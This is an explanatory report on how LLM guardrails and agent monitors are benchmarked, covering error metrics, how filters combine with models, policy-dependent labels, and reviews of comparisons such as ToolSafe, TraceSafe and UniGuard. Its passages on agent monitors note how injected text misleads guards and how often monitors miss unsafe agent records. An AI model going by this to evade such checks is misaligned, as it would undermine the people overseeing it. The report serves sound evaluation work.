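# Standardised evaluation of LLM guardrails and why results for mitigation methods are hard to compare

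## What guardrails do and how they are scored

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model (LLM) that screens, blocks or changes what goes into the model or comes out of it. LLMs power chatbots and coding assistants. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a response. Because some prompts ask for help with a crime and some responses contain abuse, private data or made-up facts, companies rarely release a model to the public without guardrails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists several kinds: banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable and, where the main model can run code or call other software, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run.

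Many of these checks depend on a guardrail model, a classifier that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and sometimes adds which rule the text breaks. The classifier is often itself a language model. The rules come from a safety policy, a written statement of which content counts as a violation. Each product's developers decide what happens after the label. They can log the event, filter or modify the content, or pass control to a human, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

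Buyers and researchers compare guardrails by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. Dozens of benchmarks exist, and published scores are seldom comparable.

### Before the model, after it, or inside it

An input guard screens the prompt before the main model receives it. An output guard screens the response before the user sees it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives a reason for each in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026). Stopping a bad prompt early avoids running the main model. An output guard catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, such as an inappropriate picture generated from a harmless description. However, an output guard can slow the product down, because the system may have to hold the text back until the check has finished. Some products use both guards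 and some only one.

Other tools act while the model is still writing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, describes software that restricts the output to set patterns or a list of options, or blocks whole topics. Such a tool can shape a response without classifying it, so it is awkward to score as a yes/no classifier.

A model can also refuse a request with no guardrail present. Developers train it on examples and feedback until it tends to refuse certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Bengio and colleagues treat training safeguards and deployment safeguards as separate layers. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise lists safety training, system prompts (standing instructions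 that take priority over the user's), and input and output filters as three separate safeguards.

A trained refusal and a blocked prompt can look identical to the user, but testers have to evaluate them differently. A guardrail model can label prompts without the main model running, whereas a trained refusal appears only in the main model's response, which a person or program must then classify as a refusal or not. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters that the original company ran on its own servers. Products increasingly use several of these layers together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors. When such a product rejects a harmful request, a tester cannot tell from the outcome alone which layer stopped it.

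### Hallucination checks and the wider class of mitigation methods

A hallucination is output that the available evidence contradicts or does not support. It need not be dangerous in the way weapon instructions are, and the user has usually done nothing wrong. But a hallucination check that can block or flag a response does the same job as a toxicity filter, since both compare finished text with a standard and return a verdict. They differ only in the standard, which is a safety policy for the toxicity filter and a source document or the facts of the world for the hallucination check.

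Researchers and vendors group hallucination detection with other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues class the detection of factually incorrect outputs as a technical safeguard that prevents malfunctions rather than misuse. Commercial products combine both kinds of protection. *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory from Agent Security Index, lists Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as having word filters, denied topics and personal data removal alongside "contextual grounding" checks, which look for hallucinations by comparing an answer with a reference text. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, a vendor's own ranking, includes hallucination detectors in the same leaderboard as a check for mentions of a client's competitors.

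Detection is one way to reduce hallucinations or harmful answers. A mitigation method is any technique meant to lower the rate of bad outputs like these. The term covers guardrails, retrieval (fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt), changes to the wording of the prompt, and further training. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "mitigation" in a similarly broad way. It includes measures inside the model and in the system around it, and classifiers are one of several kinds.

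The term "guardrail" covers methods that have to be measured in different ways. A filter that only flags text leaves the response unchanged, so a tester can look up whether each response was really bad and mark the filter right or wrong. Retrieval or further training changes what the model writes and gives no verdict to mark, so the tester has to judge the answers from before and after the change and compare the failure rates. Much of what follows about counting errors therefore applies directly to guardrails that return a label, and only indirectly to the rest.

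### Counting the errors

A guardrail can fail by letting a forbidden text through or by stopping a permitted one. Amer and colleagues point out that a guard can avoid the first failure by blocking everything, or the second by passing everything. They prove that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard can avoid both failures only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run does not, if it covers all possible programs.

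The proof does not establish how often a guardrail errs in practice, which has to be measured. Amer and colleagues stress that a guardrail may still be accurate enough to be useful. They recommend writing requirements for such policies as a tolerated error rate under a stated distribution of use and against a stated adversary, neither of which a percentage alone specifies.

Scoring a guardrail starts with a table of four outcomes, usually called a confusion table. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones, and a guardrail flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the harmless ones.

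| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless prompt | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the guardrail raised a flag. Five common measures come out of these four counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
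- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 0.05.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that it lets pass, or one minus the false positive rate: 855 / 900 = 0.95.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 0.64.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71.

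The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. The false positive rate compares them with all harmless prompts, while precision compares them with correct alarms. This guardrail wrongly flags 45 of 900 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 5%. Because it raises only 80 correct alarms, more than a third of its alarms (45 of 125) are false.

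Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the guardrail classifies correctly, is 93.5% here. It is a poor measure when harmful prompts are rare, since a guardrail that never flags anything would still score 90% on this test. F1 handles such extreme cases better because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A guardrail that flags all 1,000 prompts has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 is only 0.18.

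F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), ignores true negatives and gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. Suppose a second guardrail flags 64 of the harmful prompts and 16 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall 0.64, the reverse of the figures above, so its F1 is also 0.71, although it misses 36 harmful prompts instead of 20 and blocks 16 harmless ones instead of 45. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service might prefer a more permissive guardrail and a child-safety tool a stricter one, so it reports recall and specificity alongside its headline F1.

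*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 comparison of 14 guardrail models, calls recall the critical metric for safety, on the ground that missing harmful content is the greater risk. That may well be right for some products, but ranking by recall alone would put a guardrail that blocks everything at the top.

### The parts of a benchmark

Filling in the table above requires knowing which 100 prompts were harmful and what the guardrail decided about each prompt. A benchmark has to supply both, and it has four parts.

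Each item is a test case, which for a guardrail model is usually a prompt, or a prompt together with a response. XSTest, one of the three datasets that Artificial Analysis used, has 450 hand-written prompts, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but contain words that often turn up in unsafe requests. It is designed to expose over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of harmless requests.

Each item has a label, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. A person or a model chooses the label by judging the item under some safety policy. If the label is wrong, a guardrail's correct answer is counted as an error.

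A test also needs a rule that turns the system's output into a label, and the tester has choices to make in setting it. Some guardrail models answer "harmful" or "unharmful", some answer yes or no, and some produce a short structured record. Others return a score, and the tester has to pick the threshold above which an item counts as flagged. WildGuard, a guardrail model from the Allen Institute for AI, outputs three labels at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. The tester decides which of them to count. Where the output is free text, as with a chatbot's answer, the rule may be a rubric, a written set of grading criteria that a human or another LLM applies.

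The last part is the metric, the formula that condenses all the right and wrong answers into a number such as recall or F1.

In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, treats the scoring rule as the most important factor in comparing models. The Network argues that testers may have good reasons to prompt two models differently, but should always score the outputs with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise differences in scores could come from the grading rather than the models. It also notes that it calls a single set of tests an "evaluation", whereas others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity.

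Since all four parts affect the result, a score describes a system together with a benchmark. For example, the guardrail above wrongly flagged 45 of 900 harmless prompts. If 300 of those prompts were replaced with safe questions that contain many alarming words, like those in XSTest, the same guardrail might wrongly flag 20% of the new prompts and, as before, 5% of the remaining 600. False positives would then rise from 45 to 90, precision would fall from 0.64 to 0.47, and F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.59.

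Even when the benchmark items stay fixed, a single accuracy figure could mean two different things. In a 2026 report on AI evaluation, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. People who buy a guardrail care about its performance on the wider population, but the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions.

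### Two statements, two years apart

In 2024 Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez presented GuardBench, a large collection of safety datasets. They complained that results for guardrail models were hard to compare across papers because there was no standard benchmark. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis wrote that there was still "no common standard for evaluating these models".

Both statements introduced the researchers' own comparisons, and people presenting a new way to measure guardrails have some reason to exaggerate the lack of existing ones. Sources without that interest say much the same about the wider field. Bengio and colleagues ended their 2025 survey by attributing the uncertainty about how well safeguards work partly to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, says that consistent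 practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network's July 2026 guide excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

The two comparisons of guardrail models already mentioned have no dataset in common and prioritise different metrics. Artificial Analysis averaged F1 over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* put recall first and drew its 79,331 items from HarmBench, StrongREJECT, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails. If a guardrail model did well in one and badly in the other, a buyer could not tell from the published scores alone whether the items, the labels or the metric had made the difference.

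## Whether the test covers a filter, a model or a whole product

Artificial Analysis published two safety comparisons in 2026, one of guardrail models in June and one of AI models in December. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the December comparison, a Safety Index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques. A test of a commercial model may also include a filter, because developers usually reach the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the provider's servers, where the provider may run its own checks. The launch article has a section on refusals by the API and refusals by the model.

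Published scores cover at least four kinds of system: a classifier that receives only prompts, a classifier that receives responses, a model with its filters attached, and an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment service). A good score for one is weak evidence about the others, even when the test items are the same.

### From a filter's recall to a product's failures

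Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model with no filter, and the model complies with 100 of them. The tester then runs a filter on the same prompts, and the filter flags 800, a recall of 0.80. In a product that combines the two, a harmful request succeeds only if the filter misses it and the model complies.

The filter misses 200 prompts. If those 200 include none of the 100 that the model complies with, no harmful prompt succeeds. If they include all 100, then 100 prompts succeed, or 10% of the total, the same as with no filter. The product's failure rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 10% for the same filter recall of 0.80.

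Multiplying the two rates (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%) gives the share of requests that succeed only if the filter is equally likely to miss the prompts that the model answers and the prompts that it refuses. There is little reason to expect this. Innocent wording may get a request past both the filter and the model, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples, and this overlap pushes the combined failure rate towards 10%. Training the filter on requests that the model has mishandled before pushes the rate towards 0%.

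More generally, let *c* be the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with and *m* the share that the filter misses. The share *s* that succeeds against the product lies within these limits:

max(0, *c* + *m* − 1) ≤ *s* ≤ min(*c*, *m*)

The same filter would leave a failure rate between 10% and 20% if it were paired with a model that has almost no safety training and complies with 900 of the 1,000 prompts. To get an exact figure, the tester has to know what share of those 900 prompts get past the filter. A test of the filter alone cannot provide that number, because it depends on the model the buyer plans to use.

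The ranking of two filters can even reverse. Here are two of them in front of the first model:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 900 prompts that the model refuses | 740 | 610 |
| Flags among the 100 prompts that the model complies with | 60 | 90 |
| Recall on all 1,000 prompts | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Harmful requests that succeed | 40 (4%) | 10 (1%) |

Filter A would rank first on a leaderboard, but this model is safer with filter B. Even without a filter, the model would have refused most of the extra prompts that A catches. Catching them still saves the cost of running the model, and it would matter more with a model that refuses less.

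An output guard detects harmful responses, so the arithmetic is different. The same 1,000 prompts produce only 100 harmful responses, so an output guard that flags 80 of them lets 20 through, for a failure rate of 2%. An input guard and an output guard with the same recall of 0.80 can therefore leave a product with quite different failure rates. But the output guard's recall of 0.80 holds only for responses from this model. Many benchmarks contain stored responses from other models, on which the guard may do better or worse.

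Adding layers also increases the number of harmless requests rejected. If the model refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless requests and the filter flags 50, the product rejects between 50 and 80, depending on how many requests both reject. Tested separately, the filter would have a rejection rate of 5% and the model 3%.

### What the June 2026 comparison tested

Artificial Analysis tested guardrail models on their own, and only on prompts. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written examples, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts from the public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, and the remaining 450 were the hand-written prompts of XSTest. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic. WildGuardTest also has labels for responses and refusals, but Artificial Analysis did not score responses. If a guard's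 template had a slot for the assistant's answer, the testers left it empty.

The testers set each model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its output, to zero wherever the system allowed it. They then converted the various answer formats into "safe" or "unsafe". They aimed to run every guard in the way its makers document, which led to four kinds of set-up. (In the names below, "8B" means eight billion weights.)

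| Set-up | Instructions that the guard received | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Native | The model's own template or moderation API, with nothing added | omni-moderation, two versions of Llama Guard (3 8B and 4 12B), two of Nemotron Content Safety (3 and 3.5), Qwen3Guard Gen 8B |
| Vendor prompt | A prompt template from the maker's documentation | Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, WildGuard |
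| Tester's policy | A safety policy by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and -120B, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, ShieldGemma 9B |
| General model with a prompt | A short classifier instruction by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-20B and -120B |

Artificial Analysis published its prompts with the results, which makes the test unusually easy to inspect, and describes the general models as an exploratory baseline. The scores appear in interactive charts, and the article's text gives no figures for individual models.

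Several of these choices help some systems more than others. Scoring only prompts suits a guard that specialises in prompts and doesn't measure anything else a guard can do. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard that accepts a prompt and, optionally, an image, a response and a user-supplied policy, but the comparison used only the prompt.

The guards that need a policy did not all get equally detailed ones. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard has definitions, nine groups of forbidden content, an exemption for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and six worked examples, while ShieldGemma's is two sentences long. Those two sentences also cover more than the four categories that ShieldGemma's makers advertise, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this made its task broader and no easier. All the policies for this group exempt educational and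 fictional discussion, which probably helps on XSTest, where safe prompts contain alarming words. The native guards had only whatever exemptions their makers had trained into them.

WildGuard may have had a different kind of advantage. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, so the guard's training labels probably follow much the same rules as the test labels. WildGuardTest is one of three equally weighted datasets in the headline average.

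NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison and makes four of the 15 models in the table. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and nothing in the published method suggests otherwise. However, all four NVIDIA models ran with NVIDIA's own template or prompt, while some competitors depended on a policy that the testers wrote. This difference follows from the sensible rule of running each guard as documented, but it means that a low score for ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian could be partly due to the testers' policy.

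### The same guards on other inputs

How far can a prompt score mislead about other uses? Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, ran the same guards on several kinds of input. They list six ways in which the input can vary:

- the thing under judgement, such as a request, a response or an agent's behaviour
- the form of the interaction, from a single message to a long series of tool calls
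- who is acting, such as a user, one agent or several agents
- how much of the surrounding context the guard receives
- whether a safety policy comes with the input
- the format, such as plain text, a chat transcript or a structured log

Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard for prompts and responses, had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.85 on four sets of prompts and 0.66 to 0.86 on four sets of responses. Neither kind of text was consistently easier. The guard did better on prompts in WildGuardTest (0.85 against 0.76) but on responses in Aegis 2.0 (0.83 against 0.77).

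On agent records, the guard's F1 fell to 0.10. With no false alarms, that would correspond to a recall of only about 0.05. Larger guards did no better, with a four-billion-parameter version of the same guard scoring 0.08 and Llama Guard 3 8B scoring 0.07. AgentDoG-4B, a guard for agent records, scored 0.71. PolicyGuard-4B, another specialised guard, scored 0.88 on a benchmark of policy violations but 0.07 on the agent records.

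Pham and colleagues were presenting their own guard, trained on the same safety cases in several formats, so poor results for other guards support their argument. They also tested the older guards on a kind of input that those guards were not designed for. Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as unsafe, since a guard trained to recognise threats and hate speech may have no category for an agent that sends a file to the wrong person. Even so, a drop from about 0.8 to 0.1 is too large for a buyer to ignore.

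The agent records came from *ATBench* (2026). Each is a complete record of user requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. Each record has one label, safe or unsafe, with none for individual steps. The benchmark therefore tests whether a guard can recognise an unsafe record after the fact. It does not measure how often agents misbehave, or whether a guard would have flagged the problem in time to prevent harm.

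*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a version of ATBench with 250 safe and 250 unsafe records, which average about nine turns and involve 1,575 different tools. With this even split, a guard that flagged every record would have an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI, also scored 0.67 in the comparison by Pham and colleagues, but the F1 alone doesn't show whether it flagged every record.

If a guard accepts only one turn at a time, the tester has to combine its verdicts into one for the whole record. A natural rule is to call a record unsafe if the guard flags any turn, which makes false alarms more likely in longer records. If the guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag about 37% of harmless nine-turn records (1 − 0.95⁹).

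*ToolSafe* (2026) tests guards on single tool calls, which they have to judge before the agent makes them. Most guards did well when the user had asked for something harmful, but much worse with prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in material that the agent processes, such as a web page. In some tests several guards had high recall but low F1, because injected text earlier in the record made them flag harmless calls. This error hardly arises in tests of isolated prompts, which have no earlier record to mislead the guard.

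Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and testers can examine that text too. *TRACE* (2026) labels the safety of the prompt, the reasoning and the final response separately. It also marks the evidence for each judgement, so testers can tell when a guard gives the right verdict for the wrong reason.

*GuardianAgentBench* tests a whole agent with its guardrail attached. The strongest set-up had an overall accuracy of 74.8%. The guardrail recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The 19.9% is the share of failures corrected, whereas recall measures the share detected. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as calling the wrong tool or failing to call a necessary one. If both rates applied to the strongest set-up and every false positive broke a correct run, then out of 1,000 tasks the guardrail would correct about 50 of the 252 failures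 and break about 4 of the 748 successes, raising accuracy to roughly 79%. An agent with more failures, or different kinds of failure, would gain a different amount from the same guardrail.

### TraceSafe-Bench and the effect of supplying rules

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general language models acting as guards and 7 specialised guardrails on agent records. Its benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, has more than 1,000 records and 12 categories of risk. Some are security threats, such as prompt injection and leaks of private data. Others are operational failures, such as made-up details in a tool call or tools whose names and descriptions do not match.

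The general models consistently did better than the specialised guardrails, which generally caught fewer than 20% of the unsafe records, according to an online summary of *TraceSafe*. Giving Llama Guard 3 8B a "schema", which appears to mean a description of the risks to look for, raised the share it caught from 19.2% to 23.2%.

The same summary reports that Qwen3-14B, a general model, caught 83.2% of unsafe records when it had to sort each record into one of four broad risk groups or call it harmless. The guard and the task both changed between the 23% and 83% results, so the gap does not show the value of supplying categories. A detection rate also leaves out false positives. To isolate the effect of the rules, a tester would have to run each system with and without them and report both missed unsafe records and false positives.

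Even general models missed certain risks. In the version of the task with specific categories, the systems labelled as harmless 67.6% of the records with made-up values in a tool call and 55.9% of those with a version conflict. It is reasonable to expect an agent monitor to catch these problems, but a content filter's policy would hardly cover them. Llama Guard's scores on the benchmark are therefore low partly because it was tested on a task its makers did not design it for.

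Chen and colleagues also found that scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on tasks that turn structured data into text, and almost none with resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. They conclude that the ability to handle formats such as tool logs matters more here than safety training. With only 20 systems, and two quite different groups among them, the correlation could partly reflect some other advantage of the general models. The result is still a reason not to choose an agent monitor by its jailbreak score.

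According to the summary, guards were more accurate on longer records, averaging about 0.54 on records of five steps and 0.60 on those of 15 or more. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because later steps show actual behaviour, while early on the guard has little to judge besides the tool descriptions. However, a monitor that needs many steps to recognise a problem may do so too late.

### Delay, cost and blocked users

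A guardrail affects a product in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, so a fuller evaluation covers security, efficiency and utility. Security is how well the guardrail defends against a range of attacks. Efficiency is the delay it adds and the memory it uses. Utility is its effect on legitimate users, which testers measure mainly by the false positive rate on harmless requests. One guardrail is clearly better than another if it does better on all three. Otherwise the buyer has to decide how much delay, or how many blocked customers, to accept to stop one more attack.

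Security, utility and efficiency also need different tests. Security depends on the model behind the guardrail, as the example of the two filters shows. Testing utility requires harmless requests like those the product's real users send, and efficiency depends on the hardware and on where the guardrail is placed.

Artificial Analysis measured delay on a fixed set of 450 prompts, 150 from each dataset, with a range of labels and lengths. Each guard received 20 uncounted warm-up requests and then the 450 prompts one at a time, and was timed until it finished its whole answer. This gives a clean comparison of guards on an otherwise idle machine, but their order could change in a service that handles many requests at once. The test also puts guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict at a disadvantage, even if the reasoning makes them more accurate.

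The testers ran all but one of the guards on their own servers, with B200-class GPUs, and timed them on the same machine. The exception was OpenAI's omni-moderation, which is available only through OpenAI's API. Its time could therefore include network delay and any queueing at OpenAI, so the method favours the other guards. But a small company without such expensive GPUs might find the hosted service faster than anything it could run itself.

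The delay users notice depends on how the product runs the guard as well as on how long the guard takes. An input guard that takes 150 milliseconds adds no wait if it runs alongside a main model that needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first word. An output guard that takes 150 milliseconds and holds back the whole response adds all of that time to the wait. In an agent that waits for a check before each of nine tool calls, the same guard would add 1.35 seconds.

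The mix of attacks and harmless requests also affects how much delay a guardrail appears to add. In the blog post *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, zihaoliu timed whole systems with and without two guardrail libraries. One of them, NeMo, added a median of 443 milliseconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. On direct attacks, the system was faster with NeMo, at 1,638 milliseconds against 1,756, because NeMo's input check stopped the request before the main model started. On harmless requests, it was roughly 600 to 960 milliseconds slower. This is one person's experiment, but the same mechanism applies to any guardrail that stops attacks before the main model starts. If these figures are treated as averages, attacks would have to make up about 84% to 89% of all requests before NeMo saved any time overall. A test set that consists mostly of attacks can therefore make a guardrail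 look much faster than it would be in a product where nearly every request is harmless.

Cost varies with traffic for the same reason. According to zihaoliu, NeMo calls a language model three times per request, to check the input, write the answer and check the output. If the input check blocks 10 of 1,000 requests and the other 990 go through all three stages, the product makes 2,980 calls, compared with 1,000 without a guardrail. The cost doesn't necessarily triple, because a check may use a smaller model or produce much less text than an answer. Artificial Analysis recommends that future tests report cost and throughput (the number of requests a guard can handle in a given time) alongside accuracy and delay.

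## Safety policies and labels that disagree

A guardrail's recall and F1 depend on which items the benchmark counts as harmful, and benchmark makers define harm differently. The same guardrail can score 91 out of 100 on one set of prompts and 69 on another, largely because the two sets follow different safety policies.

### How a label is made

The makers of a benchmark first write or borrow a safety policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guardrail models, has a policy with nine categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. It defines most of them in a sentence or two.

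Annotators or models then apply the policy to each item. The Qwen Team had more than 1.19 million training examples, too many to label by hand, so it had several versions of its own language models label them and combined the labels by vote. On a small set that people had also labelled, the combined labels had an F1 above 0.9. Test sets can be small enough for people to label in full. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for the gaming platform Roblox in which three policy experts labelled each of 2,872 exchanges.

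The last step is to merge the annotators' answers into one label. The Roblox team accepted a label when two of the three experts agreed on it. This kind of vote doesn't record how close the decision was, so an item that one expert flagged gets the same label as an item that nobody flagged. Some teams delete disputed items instead, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the kind of case that a guardrail is most likely to get wrong.

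Majority voting can correct one annotator's mistake, but it fails when most annotators depart from the policy in the same way. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe the long policy document they wrote at Cisco for each category of harm (the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines). Four annotators used these documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. About 100 of the conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted film for free. The document for non-violent crime lists piracy as a violation, but only one of the four annotators flagged it, so a majority vote would have labelled all of these requests harmless.

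For non-violent crime, three annotators disagreed on the label for 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 43 for harassment and 23 for hate speech. Three language models from different companies, reading the same policy documents, disagreed less often, on 84, 38 and 14 per 1,000 respectively. Closer reading cannot settle every case, because the policies don't cover everything. Cisco's covers the glorification of hate but has no rule on genocide denial, so annotators had to decide for themselves whether to flag a request for a persuasive article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was inflated, and one in four did.

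Some researchers would keep such disagreement. Berlin and Swanda contrast their prescriptive approach, in which annotators must apply one stated view of harm, with a descriptive approach that records how people's views vary. A guardrail output that differs from a prescriptive label breaks a rule, whereas one that differs from a descriptive label may only match the view of a minority of annotators.

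### One prompt, two correct labels

Published policies differ even where their category names are similar. Berlin and Swanda reprint several of them side by side. OpenAI's harassment category covers harassing language towards any target, including hateful content about unprotected groups such as chess players. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, explicitly allows responses that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. A response that demeans tax inspectors could therefore violate OpenAI's policy but be acceptable under AILuminate's.

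NVIDIA's AEGIS policy forbids content that encourages or helps people to use regulated substances, and its examples include tobacco and alcohol. Llama Guard 3's policy on non-violent crime mentions substances only under drug crimes. Read literally, AEGIS forbids a cocktail recipe, while Llama Guard 3 allows it. Two annotators could therefore give the recipe opposite labels and both be correct under the policy they were using.

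A guardrail can follow its own policy perfectly and still score lower on a benchmark that uses a different policy. Suppose everyone considers 40 of 100 prompts harmful and 40 harmless, and the other 20 are borderline. A strict benchmark labels the borderline prompts harmful, and a permissive benchmark labels them harmless. A guardrail that follows the strict policy perfectly flags 60 prompts. Its F1 is 1.00 on the strict benchmark, but on the permissive one, 20 false positives lower its precision to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.80. A guardrail that follows the permissive policy perfectly flags 40 prompts. Its F1 is 1.00 on the permissive benchmark but 0.80 on the strict one, where it misses 20 of the 60 prompts labelled harmful.

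Berlin and Swanda measured how much labels depend on the definition used. They had one model, GPT-5.4, label the 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category: OpenAI's, Llama Guard 3's, AILuminate's, AEGIS's, a paragraph of their own and their full document. They compared the six sets of labels with each other and with the human labels.

| Category | Disagreements per 1,000 conversations, lowest to highest pair | The same range in the 392 conversations |
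|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 to 20 | about 1 to 8 |
| Non-violent crime | 209 to 587 | about 82 to 230 |

For non-violent crime, two sources gave opposite labels to more than half of the conversations in the worst case. Berlin and Swanda argue that hate speech can be defined in one sentence, because it rests on one idea, an attack on a protected characteristic. Non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture and hacking, and a paragraph is too short to specify which of these count.

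Another possible reason for the difference is that HarmBench has no hate-speech category. Most of the conversations probably contain no hate speech under any definition, which makes it easy for the definitions to agree. A test set with many insults and ethnic jokes might produce far more disagreement. The figure for non-violent crime is harder to dismiss, because HarmBench has many requests of that kind and people use it to compare products.

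Models agree more often when they are given longer definitions. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, five models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when all used a one-paragraph definition. With Cisco's full documents, the disagreement fell below 3 per 1,000 for the stronger models. However, Cisco has not released the documents, saying that their examples could be misused, so other testers cannot adopt them. Even if models apply Cisco's definitions consistently, those definitions may not suit another company. An early version of its harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels made under it had an F1 of 0.47 against the human labels. Of the 26 conversations those labels missed, 17 were requests to make up defamatory claims about politicians. Revising the document raised the F1 to 0.65.

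### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

The Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard to handle such disagreements. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

The Qwen team had few examples of controversial content, so it used models to generate the labels. It had noticed that a model trained on a larger share of safe examples becomes more permissive. It split its training data into two halves, trained a strict model and a permissive model on each half by varying the share of safe examples, and had each pair label the half it had not seen. The team labelled an example controversial when the strict and permissive models disagreed. The label therefore marks content close to the boundary that Qwen's models learned from Qwen's data.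 The team did not compare policies to produce the label, though it may well overlap with the content on which real policies differ.

These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for the 8B model and a competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, on English prompts. The averages for the two modes are calculated here from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
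|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Strict mode scores 15 points higher on Aegis and 12 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. The dataset also affects which single-setting guardrail a buyer would choose. WildGuard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis (89.4 against 71.5) but lower on OpenAI Moderation (72.1 against 79.5).

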